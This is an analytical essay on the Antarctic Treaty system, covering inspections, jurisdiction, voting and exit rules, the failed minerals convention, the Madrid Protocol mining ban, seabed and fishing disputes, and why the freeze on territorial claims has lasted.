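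In January 2026 an American inspection team arrived without warning at the Australian, Chinese, Indian and Russian stations in the Larsemann Hills, in East Antarctica. Muntean, the State Department's senior adviser on Antarctica until 2023, explains in *The United States Staying the Course in Antarctica* (2026) that the department wanted answers about possible threats to national security. Including Australia, an ally, perhaps made it harder for China or Russia to complain that Washington had singled them out. The parties welcomed the team's report at their meeting in Hiroshima that May (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, *48th Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting*, 2026). Muntean takes the sixteen American inspections as proof that the system deters wrongdoing, but they prove only that the United States uses it, because nobody can count the violations that inspections prevented.

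Inspectors can see equipment more easily than they can tell what it is used for. In 2023 the US Defense Department conceded that the equipment at Chinese stations is "allowable under the Antarctic Treaty", but warned that it could also collect signals intelligence over Australia and New Zealand. China says it fully complies with the treaty. An inspector could not settle the dispute by looking at the equipment, because it depends on who receives the data and what they do with it.

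The duty to give notice has also weakened in practice. The American Society's note cites a judgement that it is "failing", and the Hiroshima meeting adopted a resolution asking governments to redouble their efforts to use the electronic system.

### Whose police?

A state usually applies its criminal law to everyone inside its borders, but the parties do not agree that there are any borders in Antarctica. Article VIII solves this problem for a small group: observers, scientists exchanged under Article III and the staff who accompany them. They answer only to their own state for what they do in the course of their work. An Australian inspector who damaged something at a Russian station during an inspection would face Australian law, whoever owns the land.

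Article VIII does not settle jurisdiction over anyone else, such as tourists, pilots and cooks. Scientists at their own country's station are also in this group because they have not been exchanged. For all these people, the article only preserves each party's existing position on jurisdiction, which makes it another without-prejudice clause.

Suppose a Norwegian tourist assaults a Chilean mechanic at a Russian station in the sector Australia claims. Norway could prosecute its own citizen, while Australia could argue that the assault happened on Australian soil. Chile might want to act for the victim, and Russia would have the suspect in custody. The treaty only requires the governments concerned to "immediately consult together" and look for a solution they can all accept. The drafters meant this as a stopgap until the parties adopted measures on jurisdiction, but more than sixty years later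 there is still no general rule.

Governments usually avoid conflicts over jurisdiction by leaving each suspect to his own state, but this works less well when they need each other's evidence. In May 2000 the Australian astrophysicist Rodney Marks died of methanol poisoning at the American station at the South Pole. His body was flown to Christchurch when flights resumed, and a New Zealand coroner investigated. The New Zealand police complained that the American side gave them little help, and the inquest never established how Marks came to swallow the methanol.

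### Who has a vote

The treaty created no permanent organisation. Under Article IX, the parties' representatives meet and recommend measures to their governments. Delegates must first reach consensus, which means that none of them formally objects. A measure then takes effect only when the government of every Consultative Party entitled to attend that meeting has approved it.

The second stage can take more than 20 years. In 2005 a meeting adopted an annex to the environmental protocol that would make operators in Antarctica carry insurance and pay for environmental damage. It was still not in force in 2026, when the Japanese hosts again urged the remaining governments to approve it.

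The treaty has 58 parties, and 29 of them have a vote. The twelve original signatories have theirs permanently. A state that joined later can vote only while it shows its interest in Antarctica by "conducting substantial scientific research activity", for example by setting up a station or sending an expedition. Poland, which had failed to get a seat in 1959, became the first to qualify in 1977, and sixteen others have qualified since.

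The parties have never agreed how much research counts as substantial. Daily Maverick (2025), a South African newspaper, says that a state with a vote has no legal duty to keep up its research. That is true of the original twelve, but the treaty's wording suggests that states that joined later, such as China and Germany, do have to keep it up. No state has yet lost its vote for doing too little research.

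Research alone does not earn a state consultative status, because the existing Consultative Parties decide on new ones by consensus. In September 2025 Daily Maverick described a recurring dispute in which China and Russia block Canada, while Ukraine and several Western states block Belarus. The Hiroshima meeting considered both countries again, along with Türkiye, and admitted none of them.

Outsiders have had trouble following such disputes because the meeting's rules open only the first plenary session to the public. The 2026 minutes, however, appeared within about a month. Walters (2026), in *Antarctica's 'Ice Curtain' actually cracks as secretive Treaty meeting minutes released*, credits Australia, the Netherlands and South Korea with pushing for this.

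### Disputes, amendment and exit

If parties disagree about what the treaty means, Article XI requires them to consult and to choose a peaceful method, such as mediation or arbitration. They can go to the International Court of Justice only if every party to the dispute consents in that case. If they cannot agree to do so, they must keep trying to resolve the dispute. Britain would therefore still need the consent of Argentina and Chile, which it lacked in 1956 when the Court struck out its cases against them.

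Article XI is a very weak way to resolve disputes, but that weakness helps the freeze. Many disputes over the treaty would lead a court back to the question of who owns the land, and the article lets any party keep that question from going to a judge.

The Antarctic Treaty has no expiry date. The year 2048, often given as its end, comes from the environmental protocol, which contains the mining ban, and is only the year from which any Consultative Party may ask for a review of the protocol. The Defense Department also applied the date to the treaty in 2023, when it wrote that central parts of the treaty would then be open to renegotiation. The treaty's own review clause opened much earlier.

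The parties can amend the treaty at any time, but only if every Consultative Party agrees and ratifies the change. A party without a vote that has not ratified within two years of the amendment taking effect counts as having withdrawn. Since June 1991, thirty years after the treaty took effect, any Consultative Party has been able to demand a conference to review it, but none has done so.

Such a conference would matter mainly because it could open a way out. It would work like this:

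1. The conference adopts an amendment by a majority of the parties present, including a majority of the Consultative Parties.
2. Every Consultative Party must still ratify the amendment, so one refusal is enough to stop it.
3. If it has not taken effect two years after the parties receive it, any party may give notice that it is leaving.
4. The departure takes effect two years after the notice.

A state that wants to leave can make an amendment fail by refusing to ratify it, but a majority must first adopt one. The state must then wait at least four years. The delay gives rivals a long warning of any withdrawal and time to prepare their own claims. The exit rule may also help explain why nobody has called a conference, since a failed amendment would let every party leave, including those that voted for it. General treaty law offers a few other grounds for ending a treaty, such as a serious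 breach by another party, but a state would have to prove them.

### What the design costs

The consensus rule has protected different states at different times. In 1959 the claimants were seven of the twelve signatories, so under majority voting they could have outvoted the United States and the Soviet Union. Today they have seven of twenty-nine votes, so under the same system a majority could tax or license activity in their sectors against their will. Neither group would be likely to accept the treaty with majority voting.

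The drawback is that one government can block almost any decision. At the Hiroshima meeting, an overwhelming majority wanted to list the emperor penguin as a specially protected species, after the scientific advisers had classed it as endangered. Jiji Press' *Antarctic Treaty Meeting in Hiroshima Fails to Reach Accord* reports that the listing failed after China and Russia opposed it. The Antarctic and Southern Ocean Coalition, a campaign group, called the pace of decisions "dangerously slow" in its *ATCM 2026- Closing Press Release* (2026).

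A veto does less harm where existing rules work without new decisions, as the freeze, the military ban and the right of inspection do. Article IX also lets states use their treaty rights whether or not a meeting has adopted measures to make that easier, so no government can block inspection by refusing to agree on a procedure. Deadlock does more harm where no adequate rule exists yet, as with tourism, which keeps growing while the parties are still discussing a framework for it.

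Linking votes to research also restored, in a weaker form, the incentive that Article IV had removed. A station gives a state no title to land, but it helps the state gain a vote, which carries a veto. The IPS essay calls science in Antarctica a "political currency" for this reason. Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Research Vessels and Scientific Leadership in Antarctica* reports a similar view among scientists and others, that stations and research ships give a country a geopolitical presence.

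The incentive to build stations is limited, unlike in the old race for title. A second station brings no second vote, and one country's vote does not weaken another's claim the way a hut on Deception Island could. The voting rule cannot explain why China opened a fifth station in 2024 and is planning another. Science and prestige are more likely motives, as is the practical advantage of already being in Antarctica if the treaty ever ends.

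Critics object that a research test is in practice a test of wealth. The IPS essay complains that states which do not invest get no vote, and that many of today's states were not yet independent when the twelve signed the treaty. It proposes shared stewardship on behalf of everyone. In the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Frozen Continent and the Drowning Global South*, Muhammad Irfan Sadik, who runs a coastal research organisation in Bangladesh, argues that melting polar ice threatens Tuvalu, the Maldives and Bangladesh, yet they have little influence over Antarctic decisions. He wants such countries to sit alongside the seven claimants.

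Defenders can reply that any UN member may join the treaty without anyone's consent. Under Article IX, an expedition can count in place of a station, so a small state could in principle qualify for a vote cheaply, perhaps by working with a larger one. Parties without a vote may also attend the meetings, and fifteen did so in Hiroshima.

This reply is right about the text but underrates the cost. The US Congress set aside $700 million for polar research and operations for 2026, and few governments could pay for even a small fraction of that. Canada's experience is stronger evidence against the reply, because Canada is a rich country with a serious polar programme and has not been able to get a vote either.

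But Sadik's remedy would add a veto with each new Consultative Party, and the meeting would still have no power over the emissions that melt the ice. For the penguins, the only step it could agree on against threats from outside the region was to "communicate internationally" the need to address them. With a vote, Tuvalu could help decide where tourists land and which sites need protection, but it would have no more control over sea level than it has now.

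## What happened when resources became valuable

Research can go on without an agreed owner because scientists seldom need to keep anyone else out, but oil companies do. Before a company pays to develop a field, it wants an exclusive right to the oil, a known tax rate and a court that will enforce both. Elsewhere, the state that owns the land provides all three, but Article IV leaves Antarctica with no agreed owner to do so. The United States would regard a drilling licence sold by Australia in its sector as invalid, and Australia would regard oil extracted there by an American company under American law as stolen. So whenever something in the region looked valuable, the parties needed a second agreement about its use.

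### Why the treaty is silent on minerals

Article IX lists six subjects for the parties' meetings, including living resources but not minerals. According to *Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities*, a US State Department note, the negotiators of 1959 discussed mining and decided that it was too early to deal with it. *U.S. Involvement in Antarctica and the Origin of the Minerals Convention*, a chapter of the Office of Technology Assessment's 1989 study, adds that they understood how hard a wider agreement would be to reach. Few governments then expected to find minerals worth mining.

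By 1969 companies were asking about prospecting in the seas around the continent, and the Consultative Parties took up the question the next year. In 1977, after the oil price had quadrupled, they urged their nationals and other states to refrain from all exploration and exploitation while they worked towards an agreed regime. This standstill was fairly weak, since it was only a recommendation and depended on the talks making progress. In 1981 they agreed to negotiate a full regime. The State Department note credits a new paragraph on states' positions regarding sovereignty with making that agreement possible. The paragraph, which an earlier recommendation had lacked, was a small version of Article IV.

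Nobody had found a deposit worth mining by then, or even by 1989, according to *Summary, Issues, and Options*, the opening chapter of the same study. The parties hurried partly because they thought agreement would be much easier before a major discovery than after one, when some government would know exactly what it stood to lose. They also hurried because the United Nations was taking more interest in Antarctica, and the Consultative Parties wanted to keep control of it themselves.

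### Licensing a mine without deciding who owns the ground

Six years of talks ended in Wellington on 2 June 1988 with the *Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities* (1988). According to Beck (1989), Christopher Beeby, the New Zealander who chaired the talks, presented the convention as the most important political development in Antarctica since 1959.

Article 9 of the convention essentially repeats Article IV. Another article barred any court or tribunal from ruling on matters within Article 9. Within those limits, a company with a state to sponsor it would have gone through four stages:

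1. Prospecting, meaning surveys, samples and shallow drilling to 25 metres, needed no permission. The sponsoring state had to give nine months' notice, and the company gained no right to anything it found.
2. To go further, a party had to ask a new Minerals Commission to open the area. The Commission took most decisions by a three-quarters majority, but it could open an area only by consensus.
3. A separate Regulatory Committee for that area then drew up the terms of the project, including tax-like payments, safety rules and penalties. If it approved them, the company got an exclusive right to explore.
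4. Production needed a further permit from the same committee.

No company could apply to explore until the parties had also agreed a protocol on liability for environmental damage.

A committee rather than a state would have issued the licence, so the company would not have needed to know who owned the land. The difficulty was then deciding who would sit on the committee. Each committee was to have ten members, four claimants and six non-claimants. Any state claiming the area would have a seat and could nominate the other claimants. The United States and the Soviet Union would have seats on every committee because of their bases of claim. At least three of the ten members had to be developing countries.

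Approving a project required two-thirds of the votes, including a majority of the claimants and a majority of the non-claimants. If all ten members voted, approval needed seven votes, with at least three from the four claimants and four from the six non-claimants. Two claimants could therefore block a mine together, as could three non-claimants. Australia alone could not have blocked one in its own sector at that stage, but it could have refused to let the area open to mining. Claimants therefore had an owner's power to refuse without other states having to call them owners.

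The drafters treated money in the same way. The terms of a project could include payments "in the nature of and similar to taxes" and royalties. The Commission had to spend any surplus in its own budget on research, while respecting the interests of the committee members most directly concerned. Australia could have regarded any share it received as a royalty on Australian oil, and the Soviet Union could have seen the same payment as a cost of doing business.

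*The Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities*, the Office of Technology Assessment's chapter on the deal, says developers would have faced demanding hurdles but reports that companies thought they were better off with the convention than without it. The convention's text shows that states can agree on how to license a resource without agreeing who owns it. It remains unclear whether ten governments with opposed legal positions could have run an oilfield together, because they never had to try.

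### Two claimants refuse

To take effect, the convention needed ratification by 16 of the 20 Consultative Parties that had adopted it. These had to include every state needed to fill the seats for each part of Antarctica, which in practice meant all seven claimants and both superpowers. The depositary's list, in the New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities*, has nineteen signatories and no ratifications. Australia and France were the only claimants that did not sign.

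Australia's prime minister, Bob Hawke, announced in May 1989 that his government would not sign the convention and wanted a ban on mining instead. The ocean explorer Jacques Cousteau had put pressure on Michel Rocard's government in France, gathering more than a million signatures against the convention. Two spills earlier that year helped the campaigners. In January the Argentine supply ship *Bahía Paraíso* ran aground near the American Palmer Station and leaked diesel into penguin habitat, and in March the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil in Alaska.

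The Australian government also had motives other than protecting the environment. Paul Keating, the treasurer, had already objected within the government to a deal that guaranteed Australia no royalties from land it regarded as its own. Hawke also faced an election in which green votes mattered. It is hard to say how much each motive counted, but they all favoured a mining ban, which was better for a claimant than an uncertain share of the proceeds.

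Australia and France were able to block the convention because of a rule meant to reassure them. Nobody could license mining over a claimant's objection, so each claimant needed a veto over the whole scheme, and any one of them could end it by changing its mind. The Australian Antarctic Program's *Twenty five years of the Protocol on Antarctic environmental protection* calls the two countries' role pivotal and the change of direction rapid. New Zealand, which had run the negotiations, gave up on ratification early in 1990.

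### The Madrid Protocol

The parties signed a replacement, the *Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty*, in Madrid on 4 October 1991. Article 7 is a single sentence: "Any activity relating to mineral resources, other than scientific research, shall be prohibited." The protocol took effect on 14 January 1998, once all 26 states that were Consultative Parties in 1991 had ratified it.

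A mining ban suits a freeze on claims because nobody has to decide who grants licences or collects royalties. Claimants and non-claimants can each reconcile the ban with their own view of who owns the land. When Argentina ratified the protocol, it made a declaration that ties the protocol to Article IV and so preserves the Argentine claim. The declaration is in the United Nations treaty records.

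The United States held up the text in 1991 because the draft would have let a single state keep the ban in place for ever, with no way out for the others. Article 25 of the protocol contains the compromise. Before 14 January 2048, the parties can amend the protocol only if every Consultative Party agrees and ratifies. From that date the rules change:

- Any Consultative Party may ask for a conference to review the protocol. If none asks, there is no conference.
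- The conference can adopt an amendment by a majority of all parties, which must include three-quarters of the 26 states that were Consultative Parties in 1991. That is 20 of them.
- The amendment takes effect when three-quarters of the current Consultative Parties ratify it, including all 26 of the 1991 group.
- An amendment to the mining ban must come with a binding legal regime for deciding whether mining is acceptable and on what conditions. That regime must safeguard the interests of all the states that Article IV protects.

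Under the third rule, any one of the 26 can block a change. The 26 include the seven claimants, the United States, Russia, China and India. Of today's 29 Consultative Parties, only Bulgaria, Ukraine and the Czech Republic lack this veto. Under the final rule, the parties cannot delete the ban without first agreeing on something like the 1988 convention, which they failed to bring into force.

A party may give notice of withdrawal from the protocol if an amendment to the ban has been adopted but has not taken effect within three years. Withdrawal takes effect two years after notice, so even if a conference adopted an amendment in 2048, no party could leave by this route before 2053. No party could do this alone, because 20 of the 1991 group would first have to vote for the amendment.

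The ban therefore does not expire in 2048, though newspapers often report that it does. The parties have tried to correct this several times. In June 2016 all 29 Consultative Parties adopted a resolution, proposed by the United States, to keep the ban "as a matter of highest priority". Maritime Professional's *ATCM Reaffirm Commitment to Ban on Mining in Antarctic* (2016) explains the resolution partly as a response to such reports, and Pew Charitable Trusts' *Antarctic Treaty Members Reaffirm Commitment to Mining Ban* (2016) also says that the ban does not expire in 2048. The parties made a further declaration in Helsinki in 2023.

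Daily Maverick fairly objects that these statements are too reassuring, because the protocol does allow a review and an exit. From 2048, the vote needed to adopt an amendment falls from unanimity to a large majority, and if an adopted amendment is not ratified, every party gains a right to leave that it does not have today. A country that wanted to mine might find it easier to persuade 20 governments to vote for a mining regime that it expected to go unratified than to persuade 26 to ratify one.

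A state that left the protocol would still be a party to the Antarctic Treaty, so its mining would not count towards a territorial claim. Like the oil companies in 1970, it would also have no one who could give it a title to the oil that other governments accepted.

### Russian surveys and the oil nobody has drilled for

The ban's exception for scientific research allows seismic surveys, which are also useful to a future miner. A survey ship fires pulses of sound at the seabed and records the echoes, which show how thick the sediment layers are and where they fold. A geologist reconstructing the ice sheet's history and an oil company looking for places where oil could be trapped would want much the same data.

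Russia has run such surveys off Antarctica for decades, using ships that stop at Cape Town on the way. In early 2020 the state geological company Rosgeo announced that the *Akademik Alexander Karpinsky* had surveyed about 4,400 kilometres of lines in the Riiser-Larsen Sea, off the Norwegian sector, to assess the shelf's oil and gas potential. It said the region's basins might hold 70 billion tonnes of hydrocarbons.

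In May 2024 British newspapers reported that Russia had found 511 billion barrels of oil in the Weddell Sea, in waters off the British sector. The figure seems to be the older, general estimate of 70 billion tonnes, converted at the usual 7.3 barrels to the tonne, rather than a discovery. In the 1970s a US Geological Survey guess of about 45 billion barrels off West Antarctica also spread more widely than the evidence justified.

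Nobody has drilled an exploration well for oil anywhere in Antarctica. The closest anyone has come was in 1973, when the research ship *Glomar Challenger* found traces of gas in cores from the Ross Sea. Seismic surveys can show that a basin has the right shape and thickness to hold oil, but only a well can show whether it does and how much a company could recover at a profit. By the industry's definition, Antarctica therefore has no oil reserves. Existing estimates are based on analogy with better-known basins. Any producer would also have to work through sea ice and icebergs, far from any market.

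It is unclear whether the surveys are legal, although Russia has assured the other parties that they are scientific. In the 1970s the parties recognised that geophysical research would sometimes use methods "virtually indistinguishable" from prospecting, in the words of the State Department note. They instead distinguished research by its obligations to give advance notice and make observations freely available. Russia probably does well enough by that test, since it has put many of its older seismic lines into the library that Antarctic geologists share. It would do less well on a test of purpose, given what Rosgeo announced. Article 7 does not specify which test applies, and inspectors cannot resolve the question because the treaty lets them board ships only where the ships load or unload.

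The surveys earn Russia no legal credit, but like a long-established station they may give it a practical lead if the ban ever ends.

### The seabed off the claimed coasts

In law, a continental shelf is the seabed where only the coastal state may exploit minerals. Under the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, it extends at least 200 nautical miles from the coast, and farther where the submerged edge of the continent lies beyond that distance. A state that wants more than 200 miles has to send its data to the Commission on the Limits of the Continental Shelf, a body of 21 scientists. Limits that the state then sets on the basis of the Commission's recommendations are final and binding. The deadline for sending the data was May 2009 for most of the states concerned.

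This created a problem for the Antarctic claimants. Filing might look like enlarging a claim, but staying silent might look like admitting that they had no coast there. They solved the problem in different ways.

| State | Filed | Treatment of the Antarctic shelf |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Australia | November 2004 | Included the data and asked the Commission not to act on it for the time being |
| New Zealand | April 2006 | Left it out and reserved the right to file later |
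| United Kingdom | May 2008 | Left it out and reserved the right to file later |
| Argentina | April 2009 | Included the data in its ordinary submission |
| Norway | May 2009 | Included the data and asked the Commission not to act on it for the time being |

Australia went first, apparently after sounding out the other governments. The United States replied that it recognised no state's rights over the Antarctic seabed, but welcomed Australia's request that the Commission take no action on the Antarctic data. Russia, Japan, Germany, the Netherlands and India sent similar notes. The Commission did not consider the Antarctic data. It reviewed the shelf around Heard Island, an undisputed Australian possession north of 60° South, in the ordinary way, although part of that shelf extends into the treaty area.

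Britain, which disputes the territory, and several non-claimants objected to Argentina's filing. The Commission declined to consider the Antarctic part. In 2020 Argentina wrote the outer limits of its whole shelf into national law, including the part off Antarctica.

Whether any of this enlarged a claim depends on what a claim to a coast includes. The claimants have a stronger argument for the continental shelf than for the exclusive economic zone, because a 1958 convention had already recognised coastal states' rights over the shelf. On this view, Australia's filing only gave the limits of a shelf that already came with the coast.

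Critics can answer that the shelf as defined in 1958 was much smaller. It ended where the water became 200 metres deep, or as far beyond that as anyone could work the seabed. The weight of the ice has pushed Antarctica's shelf down to around 500 metres in many places, which was too deep for any industry of the time. Critics would argue that a claim now stretching hundreds of miles out to sea has grown in the ordinary sense of the word. The claimants' best reply is that the 1958 definition already provided for the area to grow with technology.

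Filing data together with a request that nobody act on it probably stays within Article IV, because it changes no one's rights. A final and binding limit would have been much harder to defend, but the Commission's refusal meant that nobody had to settle the question. Argentina's statute comes closest to enlarging a claim. If no state owns the coast, as the non-claimants maintain, the seabed offshore should logically belong to the international area that the UN's seabed authority manages for all countries. The Consultative Parties that reject the claims have not pressed this argument hard, since it would give an outside body a say in Antarctica. The minerals convention had also avoided the issue, as it would have applied to the seabed as far as the edge of the continental shelf without indicating whose shelf it was.

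### Fish and two readings of one phrase

Unlike mining, fishing was already under way. Soviet trawlers took about 400,000 tonnes of marbled rockcod around South Georgia in a single season at the end of the 1960s, and the stock collapsed. Governments then began to worry about krill, the small crustacean that whales, seals and penguins eat. The parties had regulated sealing in 1972, before an expected revival that never came, but according to The Antarctic Sun, the US Antarctic Program's newspaper, they regulated fishing in response to overfishing that had already depleted many stocks. They signed the Convention on the Conservation of Antarctic Marine Living Resources in Canberra in May 1980.

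The convention covers the sea as far north as the line where cold Antarctic water sinks below warmer water, which in places is well north of 60° South. It therefore includes islands such as Kerguelen, which everyone accepts is French, as well as the waters off the contested continent. France would not sign anything that weakened its fishing zone there. The claimants wanted the same protection for their Antarctic coasts, but the non-claimants would not accept that Antarctica had any coastal states.

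The drafters found wording that both sides could sign. Nothing in the convention prejudices any right or claim to exercise "coastal state jurisdiction under international law" within the area it covers. Non-claimants read the quoted phrase as applying only to Kerguelen and the other undisputed islands, while claimants read it as applying to their Antarctic sectors too. Lawyers call this the bifocal approach, and the 1988 minerals convention reused the phrase. In practice, France enforces its own rules around Kerguelen. In the waters off the continent, an international commission sets the catch limits and each state enforces them on its own ships.

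That commission also works by consensus. In 2009 it promised to create a network of marine protected areas. It set one up south of the South Orkney Islands that year and a very large one in the Ross Sea in 2016, but has added none since. *Antarctic protection talks fail for 10th year amid krill fishing dispute* (Heilprin, 2026) reported that the latest annual talks closed on 30 October 2026 without new protected areas or revised krill rules, the tenth such year in a row. The article's source for the outcome is Antarctica2030, a conservation campaign whose release Eco News published as *The Tide Is Turning* (2026).

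The campaigners saw signs of progress. China proposed a protected area of its own, and members agreed to meet before the next session to work on the Antarctic Peninsula proposal and the krill rules together. Campaigners have some reason to sound hopeful, but a Chinese proposal is new, since China and Russia have been the main opponents of new protected areas for years. They ask for more research first, and they point out that the 1980 convention defines conservation to include "rational use", which they read as a right to fish. That phrase too has two readings, but here the split is between fishing states and conservation-minded ones, and claimants are on both sides of the argument over how much to close to fishing.

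The freeze is not the main cause of this deadlock. Argentina and Chile, which once built huts on the Peninsula to press their overlapping claims, are jointly sponsoring the protected area there. But the freeze does remove the usual remedy, which is for a state to close its own waters. Australia can close its home waters to trawlers, but doing the same off its Antarctic sector would reopen the dispute over ownership that Article IV put aside. Suspending ownership therefore took away each claimant's power to protect its sector, as well as its power to exploit it on its own terms.

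When decisions require consensus, the existing rule stays in force until the parties agree to change it. Mining is banned, so a deadlock protects the continent, which is probably the main reason the protocol has outlasted the much cleverer convention it replaced. Fishing is allowed up to a catch limit, so a deadlock there favours whoever is fishing.

Failure to agree can also leave less protection than before. From 2009, a temporary measure divided the krill catch in the south-west Atlantic, up to 620,000 tonnes a year, among four zones, so that ships could not take it all from the places where penguins feed. The measure lapsed in 2024 because members could not agree to renew it. The following season the fleet reached the full 620,000 tonnes by August, and the fishery had to close early for the first time.

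## Why the freeze has lasted and what now strains it

The freeze has held even though the agreements around Article IV have failed several times. When the krill rules lapsed in 2024, no government responded by claiming the waters. Muntean finds no new territorial claim since the treaty took effect, and no claimant that has restricted what other countries do in its sector. Historians, diplomats and lawyers give different explanations for this record, which imply different answers about when the freeze might end.

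### Poor land that costs a lot to hold

According to Howkins, Britain signed because the Peninsula was not worth holding exclusively. This suggests that the freeze lasts because no government gives up much by accepting it. If so, we would expect governments to lose interest in Antarctica while it stayed poor and to start quarrelling again as soon as it looked rich.

Governments are still interested in Antarctica. Chile has 14 facilities on the continent, Argentina 13, Russia 11 and the United States seven, according to a May 2026 AFP report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. The parties also kept the freeze when oil companies showed interest, which is some evidence against the explanation that it has lasted because Antarctica has little value. But this was a mild test, because the parties have never had to keep the freeze after an oilfield was proven there.

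The timing is a bigger problem for the low-value explanation. The Peninsula was worth just as little during the clashes of 1952 and 1953, when a hut could still count as evidence for a territorial claim. Low value made the freeze easy to accept, but it had not stopped countries from threatening force.

### Two superpowers that wanted to keep others out

Muntean gives more weight to American policy. The United States could achieve everything Eisenhower decided to seek in 1958 without owning any land. Strategists call this "denial", meaning that a state tries to keep its rivals from controlling a place instead of taking it for itself.

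The United States continued to support the freeze after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, which suggests that denying Antarctica to the Soviets had not been its only motive. Russia was closing stations for lack of money, and the United States had its best opportunity in decades to claim Marie Byrd Land. Yet a White House report of 1996 concluded that the treaty was indispensable to American research and that year-round stations protected "the U.S. position on sovereignty".

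The idea of a US claim still comes up occasionally. At a Washington conference in September 2023 John Negroponte, a former deputy secretary of state, asked what would happen if a future president claimed Antarctic territory, much as Donald Trump had offered to buy Greenland. None of the panellists gave him a real answer, but Muntean later did, arguing that the United States would have to leave the treaty, other countries would reinforce their claims or make new ones, and Washington would spend "more money, time, and effort to obtain fewer rights".

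This argument is persuasive for the United States, which can already go anywhere on the continent. In 2017 its stations had 1,399 beds, more than those of Argentina, Chile and Russia combined. The argument is weaker for China, which arrived late and has no basis of claim from before June 1961. The freeze preserves much less for China, and its reasons for staying are mainly access and a vote.

Denial by the superpowers only indirectly explains why the claimants kept to the treaty, because a claimant that broke it would have faced opposition from both superpowers.

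### What governments tell their own citizens

The ambiguity that Triggs called a possible purgatory may be one reason the freeze has lasted, because it lets each claimant keep acting as an owner at home. If so, symbolic acts should continue indefinitely, and trouble should start when somebody openly contradicts a government's version of the territory's status.

The symbolic acts have continued. *База „Есперанса“*, the Bulgarian broadcaster BNT's account of a Spanish documentary, describes how Argentina still sends several families a year to live at Esperanza, its base at Hope Bay, where they have a school and endure temperatures down to minus 45 degrees. The military government planned eight births at the base from 1978. The lieutenant colonel in charge calls living there an act of sacrifice, while the harshest critics call it a way of occupying territory in case the treaty's terms ever change.

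Under Article IV, the school and the births do not strengthen Argentina's case against another party. But they let an Argentine government tell its citizens that their country spans two continents, which makes it easier for the government to stay in the treaty. They also lead each generation to expect the land, which will make a final settlement harder for the public to accept.

### Inspectors, meetings and habit

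Diplomats prefer to attribute the freeze's survival to the trust built by working together. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Host Country Communiqué* (2026) reports that the Japanese ministers and the mayor who opened the Hiroshima meeting called the treaty one of the most successful models of collaboration and trust. Some evidence supports this view. Muntean notes that national programmes still help each other in medical emergencies whatever their governments think of one another, and that no inspection has found a breach of the military ban or of any other provision vital to national security. In La Nación's *Miryam Colacrai*, the Argentine scholar of that name recalls that Chile backed Argentina in the negotiations over the treaty's secretariat, now in Buenos Aires, although their claims overlap.

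Trust does not seem to be the main cause, because the freeze would then have been weakest at the start, and it held from the first day, before the parties had inspected anything. President Lyndon Johnson reported the first unannounced American inspections to Congress only in 1964, and the consultative meetings took place roughly every two years until the 1990s. The freeze has also held since 2022, while Russia has been at war with Ukraine, another party with a vote.

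Inspection probably helps mainly as a substitute for trust, because a government that suspects its rival can go and look. But inspection's clean record covers only the stations that inspectors have visited.

### The duty to settle disputes peacefully, and the war of 1982

Some international lawyers think law partly explains the freeze. The UN Charter requires states to settle disputes peacefully and forbids them to seize territory by force. In their view, the negotiators of 1959 had no lawful alternative to some form of cooperation. If so, one would expect the same governments to behave as well in their other territorial disputes.

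Britain and Argentina, both parties to the treaty, went to war in 1982. On 2 April Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands, which Britain governs and Argentina claims. The UN Security Council demanded the next day that Argentina withdraw, but its troops stayed. About 900 people died before the Argentine garrison surrendered on 14 June.

The UN Charter applied to the whole of the 1982 Falklands War, but the Antarctic Treaty applied only south of 60° South, where no fighting took place. Argentine and British stations on neighbouring islands in the South Orkneys, just inside the treaty area, kept operating. Both governments sent delegates to the minerals talks that opened in Wellington that June.

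Argentina and Britain both claim Southern Thule, an uninhabited island in the South Sandwich group about 60 kilometres north of the treaty's boundary at 60°S. Argentina set up a small station there in 1976 without British permission. In June 1982, after the surrender in the Falklands, a British naval force took the Argentines there prisoner. The island is about as icy and unprofitable as the South Orkneys, but because it lies outside the treaty area, an Argentine station there was an intrusion that might one day support a title. South of the boundary, Argentina had every right to run a station, and Britain lost nothing by leaving it alone.

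The Falklands War makes it hard to credit the general duty not to use force with much of the peace in Antarctica. The same duty had also applied in 1952 and 1953. The comparison between the Falklands and Antarctica is imperfect, because winter was closing in on the Antarctic coast when the fighting began, neither side had much military use for the Peninsula, and the Falklands had inhabitants whom Britain felt bound to defend. The duty may still have made using force more damaging for the attacker, since the European Community banned imports from Argentina within weeks of the invasion.

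### When it pays to stay

These explanations are compatible, because they concern different parts of the same decision. The decision can be written as a simple condition. It is an original illustration, not one taken from the literature. A party stays in the agreement while

p × v < k + s

where v is the value it puts on the contested thing, p is the chance that breakout would secure it, k is the cost of breakout, and s is the benefits of the regime that it would lose by leaving.

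Howkins argues that v was small. Superpower opposition lowered p, because a claim that neither superpower would accept is hard to secure, and it also raised k. The UN Charter raises k too. Free access, a vote and the right to inspect belong in s, and inspection also lowers p because rivals may notice preparations for breakout. The ambiguity of Article IV lowers v, which should include only what breakout would add. Argentina, for example, already has its school and its maps and would not gain them by leaving.

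The numbers below are invented and the units are arbitrary. The first row describes a claimant in 1960, and the other rows describe a future in which mining is profitable.

| Case | p | v | k | s | p × v | k + s | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Antarctica in 1960 | 0.3 | 20 | 15 | 5 | 6 | 20 | Stays |
| Mining pays modestly | 0.3 | 120 | 30 | 15 | 36 | 45 | Stays |
| Mining pays very well | 0.3 | 200 | 30 | 15 | 60 | 45 | Leaves |
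| Mining pays very well, rivals have time to prepare | 0.2 | 200 | 30 | 15 | 40 | 45 | Stays |

In 1960 the claimant stays by a wide margin. It would stay even if the regime brought it no benefits, since 6 is less than 15. That would explain how the freeze could hold before the parties had any habit of cooperating.

With the higher costs in the second and third rows, the claimant leaves once v passes 150, which is 45 divided by 0.3. In the last row, the treaty's slow exit rule could prevent that by warning rivals. If the warning cuts the chance of success from 0.3 to 0.2, the claimant stays even though the prize is just as large.

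A claimant's choice also depends on what it expects others to do. Suppose the claimant in the second row comes to believe that everybody else is about to leave. It then expects to lose the benefits of the regime whatever it does, so s drops out, and it now leaves because 36 is greater than 30. A government that is content inside a stable treaty may therefore rush out of one that it thinks is collapsing, and its departure would make collapse more likely.

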